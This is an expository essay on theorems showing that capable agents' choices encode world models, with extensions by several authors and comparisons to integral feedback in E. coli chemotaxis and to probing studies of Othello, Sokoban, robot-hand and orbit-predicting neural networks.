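The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one exactly. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions. The environment then moves to a new state, with a fixed probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as a boiler blowing up.

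In this setting, a world model is a table that estimates each of these probabilities, with a known limit on the error.

A goal consists of sub-goals, each of which is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can require a sequence of sub-goals in a fixed order, or any one of several such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

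For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a boiler is either unlit or lit, and has one button to ignite it and another to shut it off. When the boiler is unlit, pressing "ignite" lights it with probability 0.7. We want to find this number by watching an agent's choices, without pressing the buttons ourselves.

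We give the agent an either-or goal about ten attempts at lighting the boiler. It succeeds if it presses one button first and the boiler then lights at most k times, or if it presses a different button first and the boiler lights more than k times. The agent therefore has to choose an alternative before the first attempt. It can't influence the count after that, because each attempt succeeds with the same probability whichever alternative it chose.

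| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

As k rises, the best agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 7. Seven is the median number of successes, and dividing it by the ten attempts gives an estimated probability of 0.7. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state produces the table of probabilities.

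A worse agent gives a less precise estimate. Suppose δ is 0.5, so the agent need only succeed half as often as the best one. It may choose wrongly at k = 6 or k = 7, where the worse alternative is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one, but not at k = 5 or k = 8. The switch therefore comes at k = 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure examines only the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Richens and colleagues compare it with two other kinds of inference. Planning derives actions from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and an agent's behaviour. Their procedure infers the model from the goal and the behaviour. The agent's choices fix the estimate, so someone who follows the procedure can't choose among many consistent answers, as an observer who attributes beliefs to a thermostat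 can.

### How accurate the model has to be

Let P be the true probability of a transition (no longer the plant's transfer function) and P̂ the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at a depth of 51 and at most 0.011 at a depth of 5,001. These depths correspond to 25 and 2,500 attempts, because each attempt takes two sub-goals (one to get into position and act, and one for the outcome) and the opening choice takes one more. An experimenter who made the attempts and counted the successes would have a typical error of about 0.1 after 25 attempts and 0.01 after 2,500. So the agent's choices carry roughly as much information as the experiment would.

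The bound is loose when δ is small. With 2,500 attempts and the same δ of 0.1, the switch must come between k = 1,248 and k = 1,252, so the estimate is within 0.001 of the true value.

Even a poor agent must contain an accurate model of its environment if its goals are long enough. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but at a goal depth n of 451 the bound on the model's error is again 0.105. Richens and colleagues conclude that, for any δ below 1, increasing n can make the model as accurate as one likes.

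Rare events are an exception. Suppose the boiler sometimes leaks gas when it starts. Over 25 starts, the best agent would bet on no leaks whenever the chance of a leak was below 2.7% per start. It would make the same choices whether leaks happened once in 50 starts or once in a million. So an agent can be excellent at all goals of this depth without knowing how often a rare accident happens, even if the accident matters a great deal to the people in the house.

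### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and they trained ten agents for each length. They used a simpler set of either-or goals than the proof does, with a weaker guarantee.

None of the agents met the theorem's premise, because each failed completely at some goals. Each agent's worst-case δ was therefore 1, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. At a depth of 600, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is now the greatest depth at which an agent kept its *average* failure rate to 4%.

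This shows that the method tolerates some incompetence, but it is weak evidence that agents acquire models without being designed to. The agents in the experiment were designed to learn a model by estimating the transition probabilities from experience, and to plan with it. The recovery procedure had no access to those estimates and reconstructed them from the agents' choices.

That also explains why deeper goals soon stopped helping much. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. Deeper goals reveal the agent's own model more precisely, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case, showing that an agent that is nearly optimal by its own beliefs reveals those beliefs, even if they are false.

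### Immediate goals and a thermostat with a dial

The first theorem gives no useful bound at a depth of 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, about agents that are optimal for every goal they can reach at the next step. Knowing such an agent's choices does not narrow the possible values of any single transition probability.

The boiler example shows why. If the goal is to have the boiler lit after the next press, the best agent presses "ignite" whether ignition works 70% of the time or 1%, as long as the other button is worse. From such choices, we can learn at most which action is better. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

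This theorem doesn't quite apply to a thermostat with an adjustable setpoint. Temperature is continuous, and turning the dial to 21 °C doesn't set the goal of reaching 21 °C at the next moment. The thermostat also can't pursue every immediate goal. Even for agents the theorem does cover, it shows only that nobody can recover a model from their choices, not that they have none.

The reasoning behind the two theorems does carry over. Suppose the proportional-integral thermostat has settled at 20 °C with 0 °C outside, and its integral term is at 2,000 watts. If somebody turns the dial to 21 °C, the power jumps to 2,400 watts. If they turn it to 22 °C instead, the power jumps to 2,800 watts. From these jumps we can calculate the gain of 400 watts per degree, which the manufacturer chose. The jumps would be identical in a house with different walls, as long as the integral term was the same.

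Once the room has settled at 21 °C, the new power reveals the leakage, but by then information about the leakage has come from the house through the thermometer. The recovery procedure excludes this feedback because it records only the agent's first action, before anything has happened.

Suppose the heater in the house is about to go off for k hours, and an agent must bet in advance on whether the room will be above or below 16 °C at the end of that time. The room in the example takes 3.1 hours to cool from 20 to 16 °C, so a good agent bets on "above" when k is 3 and "below" when k is 4. Anyone who knew that it was 0 °C outside could infer from those two bets that the room's time scale is between about 48,000 and 65,000 seconds (it is 50,000). The thermostat cannot be given this goal, because its dial can only set a temperature.

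### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and fully observe their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, removes both restrictions, with some tradeoffs.

The method works on an agent whose choices can be random only if its failure rate, δ, is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between "at most k" and "more than k" wins half the time whatever the boiler is like. Even the best possible agent can only win every time, so the coin-tosser's δ is never above 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing about the boiler. An agent with δ below one half has to favour the better alternative whenever the odds are lopsided enough, so the method works again, with a somewhat larger error. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's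 bound on the error is about 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.013 at 5,001.

The extension to hidden states is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which could then never tell whether the boiler was lit. It holds because the goals concern the true states and set no deadline. An agent that presses buttons at random will sooner or later have made ten attempts at lighting the boiler, so it only has to get the opening bet right. As Cifuentes remarks, it can reach a goal without realizing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent for which everything looked the same could be optimal while knowing none of the probabilities. The result might also fail if there were a penalty for delay.

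Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden states by having the agent bet on what it will observe if it carries out a given series of actions. If two histories make the chances of such an outcome clearly different, a successful agent must store them differently. This resembles Wentworth's result about memory, but it allows for imperfect agents. The agent has to keep a set of predictions about its own future observations, which may be much less than a model of the hidden process that produces them.

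Cifuentes also simplified the goals. "At most seven successes or more than seven" sounds simple, but in the theorem's language the goal lists all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure in ten attempts. The new goals offer only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. With the boiler, the best agent would rather bet on three successes in a row (34%) than on one failure (30%), but would rather bet on one failure than on four successes in a row (24%). Those two choices imply that

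P³ ≥ 1 − P and P⁴ ≤ 1 − P

and so P lies between 0.68 and 0.72. It takes surprisingly little competence to give the number away, as long as it is competence at comparing risks.

### Knowing what causes what

An agent may also have to cope with changes in the environment itself. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition. To keep control of the outcome it cares about while other things shift, an agent must take account of whatever directly influences that outcome, whatever influences those influences, and so on.

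According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose a house has a window and a draught alarm that always change in the same time step. The table of transition probabilities shows how often they change together but not which one causes the other. An agent that only receives new goals in this house doesn't need to know the cause. But if somebody disconnects the alarm, an agent that believed the alarm opened the window would make bad predictions.

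The table still contains some causal information, because it gives the results of the agent's own actions. Nayebi proves that, in general, it contains no causal information beyond this. We can use the probabilities for both buttons to work out how likely the boiler is to light if the agent presses "ignite" now, but not whether it would have lit a minute ago if the agent had pressed the other button then. For that, we would need to know how chance events under one action relate to those under another, which no table of separate probabilities includes.

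### Recoverable, stored and used

The theorem shows that a predictor can be recovered from the agent's policy but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses it. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, and make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows. The word "contain" in the paper's title suggests something more, and the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), suggests it even more strongly.

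We can sometimes recover a number from a machine's choices even though the machine doesn't contain it. For the boiler and ten attempts, an engineer could write a lookup table of the best choice for each k from 0 to 10. The entry would be "more than k" for k from 0 to 6 and "at most k" for k from 7 to 10. A machine that followed this table would be a perfect agent for these goals, and we could recover the 0.7 from it. But the number 0.7 isn't stored anywhere in the machine, so the machine can't use it for anything else, such as working out the chance that two boilers both light.

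Defenders of the theorem can reply that no such table could cover every goal. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so an agent that handled them all would soon need a more compact way to find its answers, and an obvious way is to calculate them from a model. That is a good reason to expect a very general agent to use a model, but it depends on storage limits, which aren't part of the theorem. The proof needs only a small subset of the goals. In the version with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 transitions to estimate. With 25 attempts for each, a table of about 50,000 entries would be enough.

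A compact method also doesn't have to keep the model separate from the planning. In Zhu's account, a policy and a predictor of consequences answer different questions, but one system can learn both together, with shared parts. Finding out whether an agent uses an internal model of its environment requires examining the agent's internals and intervening on them.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In reinforcement learning, a model-free method trains a policy without building an explicit model. The theorem doesn't rule out such methods, but it implies that the policy of any sufficiently general agent they produced would encode the transition probabilities. Engineers can still leave out an explicit world model, but they can't avoid the difficulty of learning those probabilities.

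### Agents that are good at some things

The premise that an agent keeps its failure rate below δ for *every* goal up to depth n is hard to meet because small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99% as well as the best one at a single sub-goal would do only 37% as well at 100 such sub-goals in a row.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this difficulty for agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1, it does worse than δ allows on some sufficiently deep goal. The original theorem still holds, because it fixes a maximum depth in advance. But the new result undermines the promise of unlimited accuracy, because no imperfect agent of this kind can keep the same δ as n grows without limit. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember their progress, though their errors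 can also compound.

One response is to require only a low average failure rate, as in the experiment. Nayebi proves that this is enough to recover an approximate model, including from agents that choose at random. But the guarantee is weaker, because the bound on the average error can't fall below the average failure rate, however deep the goals are. For example, an agent might take the boiler's probability to be 0.8 when it is 0.7. In a long series of attempts, it bets wrongly only when k is between 70% and 80% of the total. This range covers a tenth of the possible thresholds, so an agent with an average failure rate of about 10% can have an error of 0.1.

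Lu and colleagues respond by giving up on a model of the whole environment. They test an agent on goals that isolate one transition at a time, and certify the transitions where its choices are good enough. For those, the error is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + P(1 − P)δ/(1 − 2δ)

This bound is tighter than the original when δ is small and the goals are moderately deep. At a depth of 100 in the experiments, it was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original. But its second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that term stays at 0.031, so the original bound is tighter at a depth of 5,001.

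The certificate's test needs the true transition probability to decide whether the agent passes, so it can audit an agent in a simulator but can't extract unknown facts about the world from a clever agent. Lu and colleagues accept this limit and call the result a "scoped audit". They also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model under which the same behaviour looks competent.

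Lu and colleagues' maze experiment shows how uneven an agent's knowledge can be. The agent had learned about a 625-position maze from limited experience. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed the test, the same agent wandered and often got stuck in loops.

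Nobody has values of n and δ to put into these formulas for AI systems in use. Evaluators usually measure the length of an AI agent's tasks by the time a skilled person would need. A programming job that takes a person all day may involve hundreds of sub-goals, but success at it doesn't show that the agent can handle every other goal with that many. An evaluator would also have to know how often the best possible agent succeeds to calculate δ. Success at long tasks does make it more plausible that an agent has the relevant knowledge, especially when it must commit itself early, but the theorem doesn't give a way to calculate the accuracy of its world model from the length of those tasks.

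Many agents have only one goal, and these need to know much less about their environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the either-or goals unnatural and instead consider an agent that maximizes a single reward. They suppose that an observer starts out completely ignorant of an environment with N states and m actions, and ask how much the observer learns from being told the best policy. The observer learns exactly N log₂ m bits, whatever the reward, as long as some states are worth more than others. This is because there are m^N possible policies, and by symmetry each is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves 1/m^N of the possible environments.

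For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, listing the best action in each state takes about 46 bits. A full description of the environment would have to specify 1,900 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues call this list a partial world model, but all of its information is about which action is best.

A simplified thermostat might distinguish three states of the room (too cold, right and too warm) and choose between heating and not heating. That allows eight possible rules for when to heat, so learning which one is best conveys three bits about the house. Under the best rule, the thermostat heats a room that is too cold, whether the room would take ten minutes or ten hours to warm up.

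## What is found inside bacteria and trained neural networks

Researchers have to examine a system's internal workings to find out whether they contain a model of its environment. Bacteria and trained neural networks are good subjects because nobody designed their parts one by one. Researchers had reason to expect a model in each, based on its behaviour or a theorem, and then looked for one.

Their findings are of three kinds, which are easy to confuse:

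- An experimenter can decode a fact about the outside world from the system's internal state.
- Changing the internal state changes the behaviour as a change in the outside world would.
- The internal state gives correct predictions about actions that the system doesn't take.

The integrator in a thermostat supports decoding and intervention, but not predictions about other heater settings.

### How a bacterium gets back to its usual rate

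The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate becomes more plentiful, the bacterium tumbles less and keeps going.

After an attractant lowers a bacterium's tumbling rate, the rate climbs back over some minutes, even though the attractant is still there. Biologists call this adaptation, and they call it exact if the rate returns all the way to its earlier level. Without adaptation, a bacterium in a uniformly rich spot would hardly ever tumble, and it could not respond to any further improvement.

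An exact return could depend on the cell's proteins happening to be present in just the right amounts. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this by changing the amounts. In one set of experiments, they engineered bacteria to let them control the level of CheR, an enzyme involved in adaptation. They filmed the cells before and after adding a large dose of attractant. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* gives the results as numbers read off the original graphs. A precision of 1 means an exact return.

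| CheR, relative to normal | Precision | Tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.13 | 0.19 | 22 |
| 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 13 |
| 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 2.23 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
| 3.26 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 4.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| 5.74 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

From the first row to the last, the level of CheR rises 15-fold, the tumbling rate more than triples, and adaptation becomes about 22 times faster. The precision of adaptation stays within 20% of exact and shows no clear trend. So a bacterium's proteins affect which tumbling rate it returns to, but they affect whether it returns little, if at all.

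### Methyl groups as an integrator

The receptors that detect the attractant carry small chemical tags called methyl groups. Methyl groups make a receptor more active, while attractant makes it less active. Active receptors cause tumbling. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups, and the enzyme CheB removes them.

A simplified model makes two assumptions. CheR is so scarce, at about one molecule for every twenty receptor complexes, that it always works flat out and adds methyl groups at a fixed rate R. CheB removes them only from active receptors. If m is the amount of methylation and a is the number of active receptors, then

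dm/dt = R − B·a/(A + a)

where B is CheB's top speed and A is a constant that describes how readily it acts. Methylation stops changing when the two rates are equal, which happens at

a = A·R/(B − R)

The formula doesn't include the concentration of attractant. At any concentration, methylation rises or falls until the number of active receptors returns to the same value. More CheR means a larger R and a higher value, which fits the rise in tumbling in the table. If CheB also worked on inactive receptors, the balance would depend on how many there were, and hence on the attractant. The number of active receptors would then return to exactly the same value only for particular concentrations and carefully tuned amounts of enzyme.

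The level of methylation is therefore a running total of how far the activity has been from its resting value, and it acts as the thermostat's integral term does. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that integral control is built into the structure of a model Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997. They also made the stronger claim that robust exact adaptation requires some form of integral control. Xiao and Doyle describe this requirement as well established for a large class of nonlinear systems in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*.

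### A theorem for systems without a designer

The Francis–Wonham theorem is awkward to apply to a cell. It assumes that the system is already divided into a plant and a controller, and it requires regulation to keep working after any small change in the plant. For the bacterium, such changes would include new direct connections between the attractant and the motor, which are hard to test.

*Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2003) proves a version that requires neither the division nor the robustness. The system has one input and one output, and the input enters its equations linearly. For every signal in some class, the output must return to zero from any starting state. The main new condition is signal detection, meaning that a sudden change in the input must immediately affect the output or one of its rates of change. This excludes a system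 whose output is stuck at zero. The signals must also keep returning close to their earlier values, which allows constants and steady oscillations but excludes ramps. Two further technical conditions hold automatically for linear systems.

It follows that some change of variables splits the system into two parts. One part receives only the system's output as input and can generate every signal in the class when that output is zero.

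Engineers usually want a disturbance to have no noticeable effect. Sontag points out that a cell often needs to detect the disturbance first and then return to normal, so it is natural to assume signal detection in biology.

For linear systems the proof is a piece of long division, and the living room shows how it works. Let D be some extra heat and Y the temperature's deviation from the setpoint. With the proportional-integral thermostat running,

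Y/D = s / (C_h s² + (k + K)s + K_i)

The numerator is s, so constant extra heat has no lasting effect. Dividing the denominator by the numerator gives C_h s + k + K, with a remainder of K_i. We can then write the same relation as

(C_h s + k + K)·Y = D − (K_i/s)·Y

The last term is an integrator driven by the temperature deviation. We found it from the response of the whole house, without knowing which part is the thermostat. The division also groups the thermostat's gain K with the leakage k, so the two parts in Sontag's theorem needn't correspond to two physical objects.

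Sontag's own example is a small model of the bacterium's receptors. Its variables are the concentrations of receptors with and without attractant bound. The sum of the two concentrations is an integrator because it changes at a rate equal to the error in activity, though neither concentration is an integrator by itself.

### An integrator with no feedback

Since the theorem allows any rewriting of the variables, it can find an integrator in surprising places. Bin and colleagues give the example of a circuit that is common in cells, in which an input u promotes both an output y and a substance x that holds the output back. With all its constants set to 1, the circuit is

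dx/dt = u − x

dy/dt = u/x − y

If u is constant, x settles at u and y settles at 1, whatever u is. This is exact adaptation, yet y has no influence on anything else in the circuit. Now define z = y − ln x. A line of algebra gives

dz/dt = 1 − y

so z is the accumulated error, as the theorem requires.

This implies little about the mechanism, as an intervention shows. Suppose an experimenter holds y at 2 by adding more of the substance. The integral term in a thermostat would change steadily in response to such a lasting error, but x stays where it was because it responds only to u. The variable z behaves as an integrator only while the equations run undisturbed. A pointer on a dial that reads the other pointer directly has the same weakness. Sontag's theorem therefore gives biologists a good reason to look for integral feedback, but they need an experiment to establish that it is there.

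In *E. coli*, receptor activity affects the rate at which CheB removes methyl groups, and experimenters have interfered with this process at several points. One of the crudest methods is to delete the gene for CheR. Otherwise normal bacteria without CheR don't tumble at all. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025) describes strains that lacked CheR and had evolved in the laboratory to regain some of their abilities. One of them responded to attractant at about the same concentrations as normal bacteria, but without its integrator it showed no sign of adapting within minutes to cancel the attractant's effect.

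Shimizu, Tu and Berg (2010), in *A modular gradient-sensing network for chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, used mutants that can't adapt, with receptors locked at various levels of modification. This amounts to setting the stored number by hand. In the model they fitted to the results, methylation and attractant push a receptor's activity in opposite directions, and their effects add up. Extra methylation therefore has the same effect as a drop in attractant.

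### What the bacterium has a model of

Someone who knew the receptors well could work out the background concentration of attractant from an adapted cell's methylation level. An adapted cell has the same activity at every concentration, so its methylation has to differ between concentrations to compensate.

The dynamics built into the cell are much simpler: "no change", as in the thermostat. Shimizu and colleagues tested the cell's response to a changing background by exposing cells to a concentration that rose by a fixed percentage every second. Because the receptors respond to the logarithm of the concentration, the cell's input rose at a constant rate. Activity settled below its resting value of about a third of the maximum and stayed there for as long as the rise continued.

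The shift was large for such gentle slopes. When the concentration rises by 0.1% a second, it takes more than eleven minutes to double, but the measurements imply that activity drops by about 0.03, or nearly a tenth of its resting value. A lasting error like this is a defect in a thermostat on a steadily cooling day, but it helps a bacterium, because lower activity means fewer tumbles for as long as conditions keep improving. A second integrator would give the cell more of an internal model and cancel the error on a ramp too, but it would make the cell a worse forager, since the cell would eventually tumble as often when swimming towards food as when swimming in no particular direction.

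*E. coli* cancels even constant backgrounds only roughly. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured adaptation to eight attractants and found that, for all of them, precision fell as concentration rose. Each receptor has only four or five sites for methyl groups, and as these fill up, CheR can no longer add more at a fixed rate. Aspartate, used in much of the work on exact adaptation, was one of the attractants to which the bacteria adapted with unusually high precision.

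Neumann and colleagues simulated 4,000 swimming cells. Cells that adapted with about 60% precision climbed a gradient nearly as fast as those that adapted perfectly, but gathered less tightly at its peak. For the amino acids serine and cysteine, adaptation fails at about the concentrations that slow the bacterium's growth. Neumann and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured this failure because it keeps cells away from harmful doses.

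The bacterium therefore doesn't strictly meet the premise of Sontag's theorem. *An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) gives a version for this case. If a family of systems has a parameter ε, and the lasting error shrinks at least in proportion to ε, then each system must contain a part that generates the outside signals to within an error of the same order. In the paper's bacterial example, ε is the difference between the rates at which CheB acts on receptors with and without attractant bound, and any difference makes the integrator slightly leaky.

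The general internal model principle lacks this kind of bound. But the result describes the limit as ε approaches zero, and gives no figure for how good the internal model has to be in a cell that recovers 80% of its activity.

### Reading the board inside an Othello network

A cell has a few kinds of protein to examine, and biochemists knew a good deal about them before anyone mentioned integrators. A neural network has thousands or millions of unlabeled internal values, so researchers use probes, small classifiers trained to predict a chosen fact from these values.

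In an influential 2022 paper, *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, solely to predict the next move in the board game Othello. The training data was 20 million games, each a list of randomly chosen legal moves. The network never received a picture of the board or any rules, but after training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

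Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the transformer was untrained.

Decoding the board from the network's internal values doesn't show that the network uses it, so the researchers altered those values until a probe decoded one disc as a different colour, then let the computation continue. If the network didn't use the board, its predictions should still have matched the old position. On boards that can arise in play, the unaltered predictions differed from the legal moves in the new position by 2.68 moves on average. After the intervention, the difference was 0.12. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach.

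The simplest probes, which can only take weighted sums, did badly in this study. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that such probes work well when they test whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. The network represented the board in different terms from those the experimenters had used, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

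One can add any legal move to the list, even one that nobody makes, and see how the network updates its representation of the board. In one test, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The retrained network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games that included that opening. So an outsider can use the network to find out where an unfamiliar move leads. The network itself does not use this information to pick winning moves, and it predicts bad moves as readily as good ones.

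Richens and colleagues distinguish this research from their own because it is a search for a representation of the current state, which isn't a world model in their sense. They also object that tests by intervention may presuppose a causal model. Someone who edits an Othello network has to decide beforehand which internal values represent a disc and how the network's predictions should change. If the predictions change in some other way, the network may not represent the board, or the edit may have disturbed something else. The bacterial experiments have less of this problem because researchers can identify the gene for CheR without a theory of what the cell represents.

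### A controller that senses what it can't measure

The Othello network doesn't control anything, but *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) describes a network that controls a robot hand using feedback, much as a thermostat controls temperature. The network was recurrent, so it carried an internal state from one moment to the next. It learned to turn a block in the hand's fingers in a simulator that varied the block's size, friction and other properties between trials, and it wasn't given their values.

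After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell in 80% of cases, from the network's internal state, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The training rewarded only turning the block. Like the integral term, this size estimate tracks a constant hidden quantity and is built up from the controller's own experience. Decoding alone doesn't establish whether the hand's movements depended on the estimate.

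### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the computer game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. A good player has to look ahead, because boxes can't be pulled and one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before each move. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for every square. It learned from 250 million moves. It is model-free, meaning it has no component designed to predict what a move will do. Yet earlier work had shown that agents of this type play better with extra time to compute, as one would expect if they were planning.

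Bush and colleagues guessed what a plan might look like inside the agent and trained probes to find it. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so they aren't known until the game ends. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

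A sufficiently complex probe might compute the agent's route itself, so its success would tell us about the probe rather than the agent. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using tiny probes, with 160 adjustable numbers each, and comparing them with probes that were given the board instead of the agent's memory. The probes given the memory did far better. Adding the memory for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent stores its plan for each square in the memory for that square.

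Together, the answers for all the squares form arrows that usually trace connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop as the agent computed. Several paths grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one example, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was impossible, then changed to a longer route that would work.

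Altering the parts of the memory that represent the plan could make the agent form a different plan and carry it out. The decoded plan therefore helps to determine the moves.

It is less clear whether the agent predicts the results of actions it doesn't take. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts under their influence. They deliberately don't require an explicit world model. The abandoned routes are the best evidence of evaluation, since the agent seems to have dropped them because of where they would lead. But the probes were trained to predict what the agent will do, not what would happen to a box after a push that the agent rejects. The agent could discard a bad route by recognizing a pattern of walls that usually leads to failure, without predicting where each box would end up.

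However, the Sokoban board changes only when the agent moves, so there is no outside process to copy. All the information about the future that the probes found concerns the effects of the agent's own actions, which is very different from a generator copy.

### Good predictions from the wrong mechanics

Accurate predictions can also make a network's model look better than it is. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

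Newton's law of gravitation governed every orbit in the simulations. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. A network that already computed forces should have needed few examples, but this one predicted them poorly. When they searched for a formula that summarized the network's predictions, they got laws that made no physical sense, and a different law for each sample of solar systems.

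The result makes sense because forecasting an orbit does not require the concept of force. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his rules are enough to forecast an orbit. An orbit is also a signal that continues by itself, so a network can reproduce it without any information about its cause, as a 24-hour oscillator does with day and night. Zhu distinguishes passive predictors, which learn regularities from observation, from models that predict how the environment responds to actions. The orbit network is a passive predictor, and it was not required to predict how a rocket would move.

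Extra training on one task is arguably an indirect test of what the network contains. The network might have something equivalent to Newton's law in a form that a short period of training doesn't reach, just as the first Othello probes missed a board representation that was there. But information in that form would be of little use in new situations, which are the reason for wanting a world model.

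Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to networks trained on Othello. When they trained one further to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were the same as on the real one. The network seems to have kept the differences between boards that mattered for its task and represented the rest less accurately. Similarly, an integrator responds to a cold front and an open window in the same way because its task doesn't require telling them apart.

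### The bacterium and the networks compared

| | Can one decode a fact about the world? | Does changing the state change the behaviour to match? | Does it predict the results of actions not taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | The background level of attractant | Yes: extra methylation acts like less attractant | No |
| Othello network | The colour of each square | Yes: predictions fit the altered board | Yes, if an outsider supplies the move |
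| Sokoban agent | Its own future steps and pushes | Yes: it carries out the altered plan | Probably to some extent, judging by abandoned routes |
| Orbit network | Future positions, but not forces | Vafa and colleagues used further training instead | It has no actions, and did badly on a new task |

The bacterium does as well as the networks in the first two columns. If decoding and intervention were enough for a world model, a cell that stores a single kind of chemical tag would have a world model. The systems differ in how much they store and in the last column.

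The bacterium does not need to predict the result of a run before starting it, because a wrong turn does little harm and the next one corrects it. It swims for a second, and if conditions have not improved, it soon tumbles and tries another direction. In Sokoban, however, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so feedback about a bad push arrives too late to correct it.
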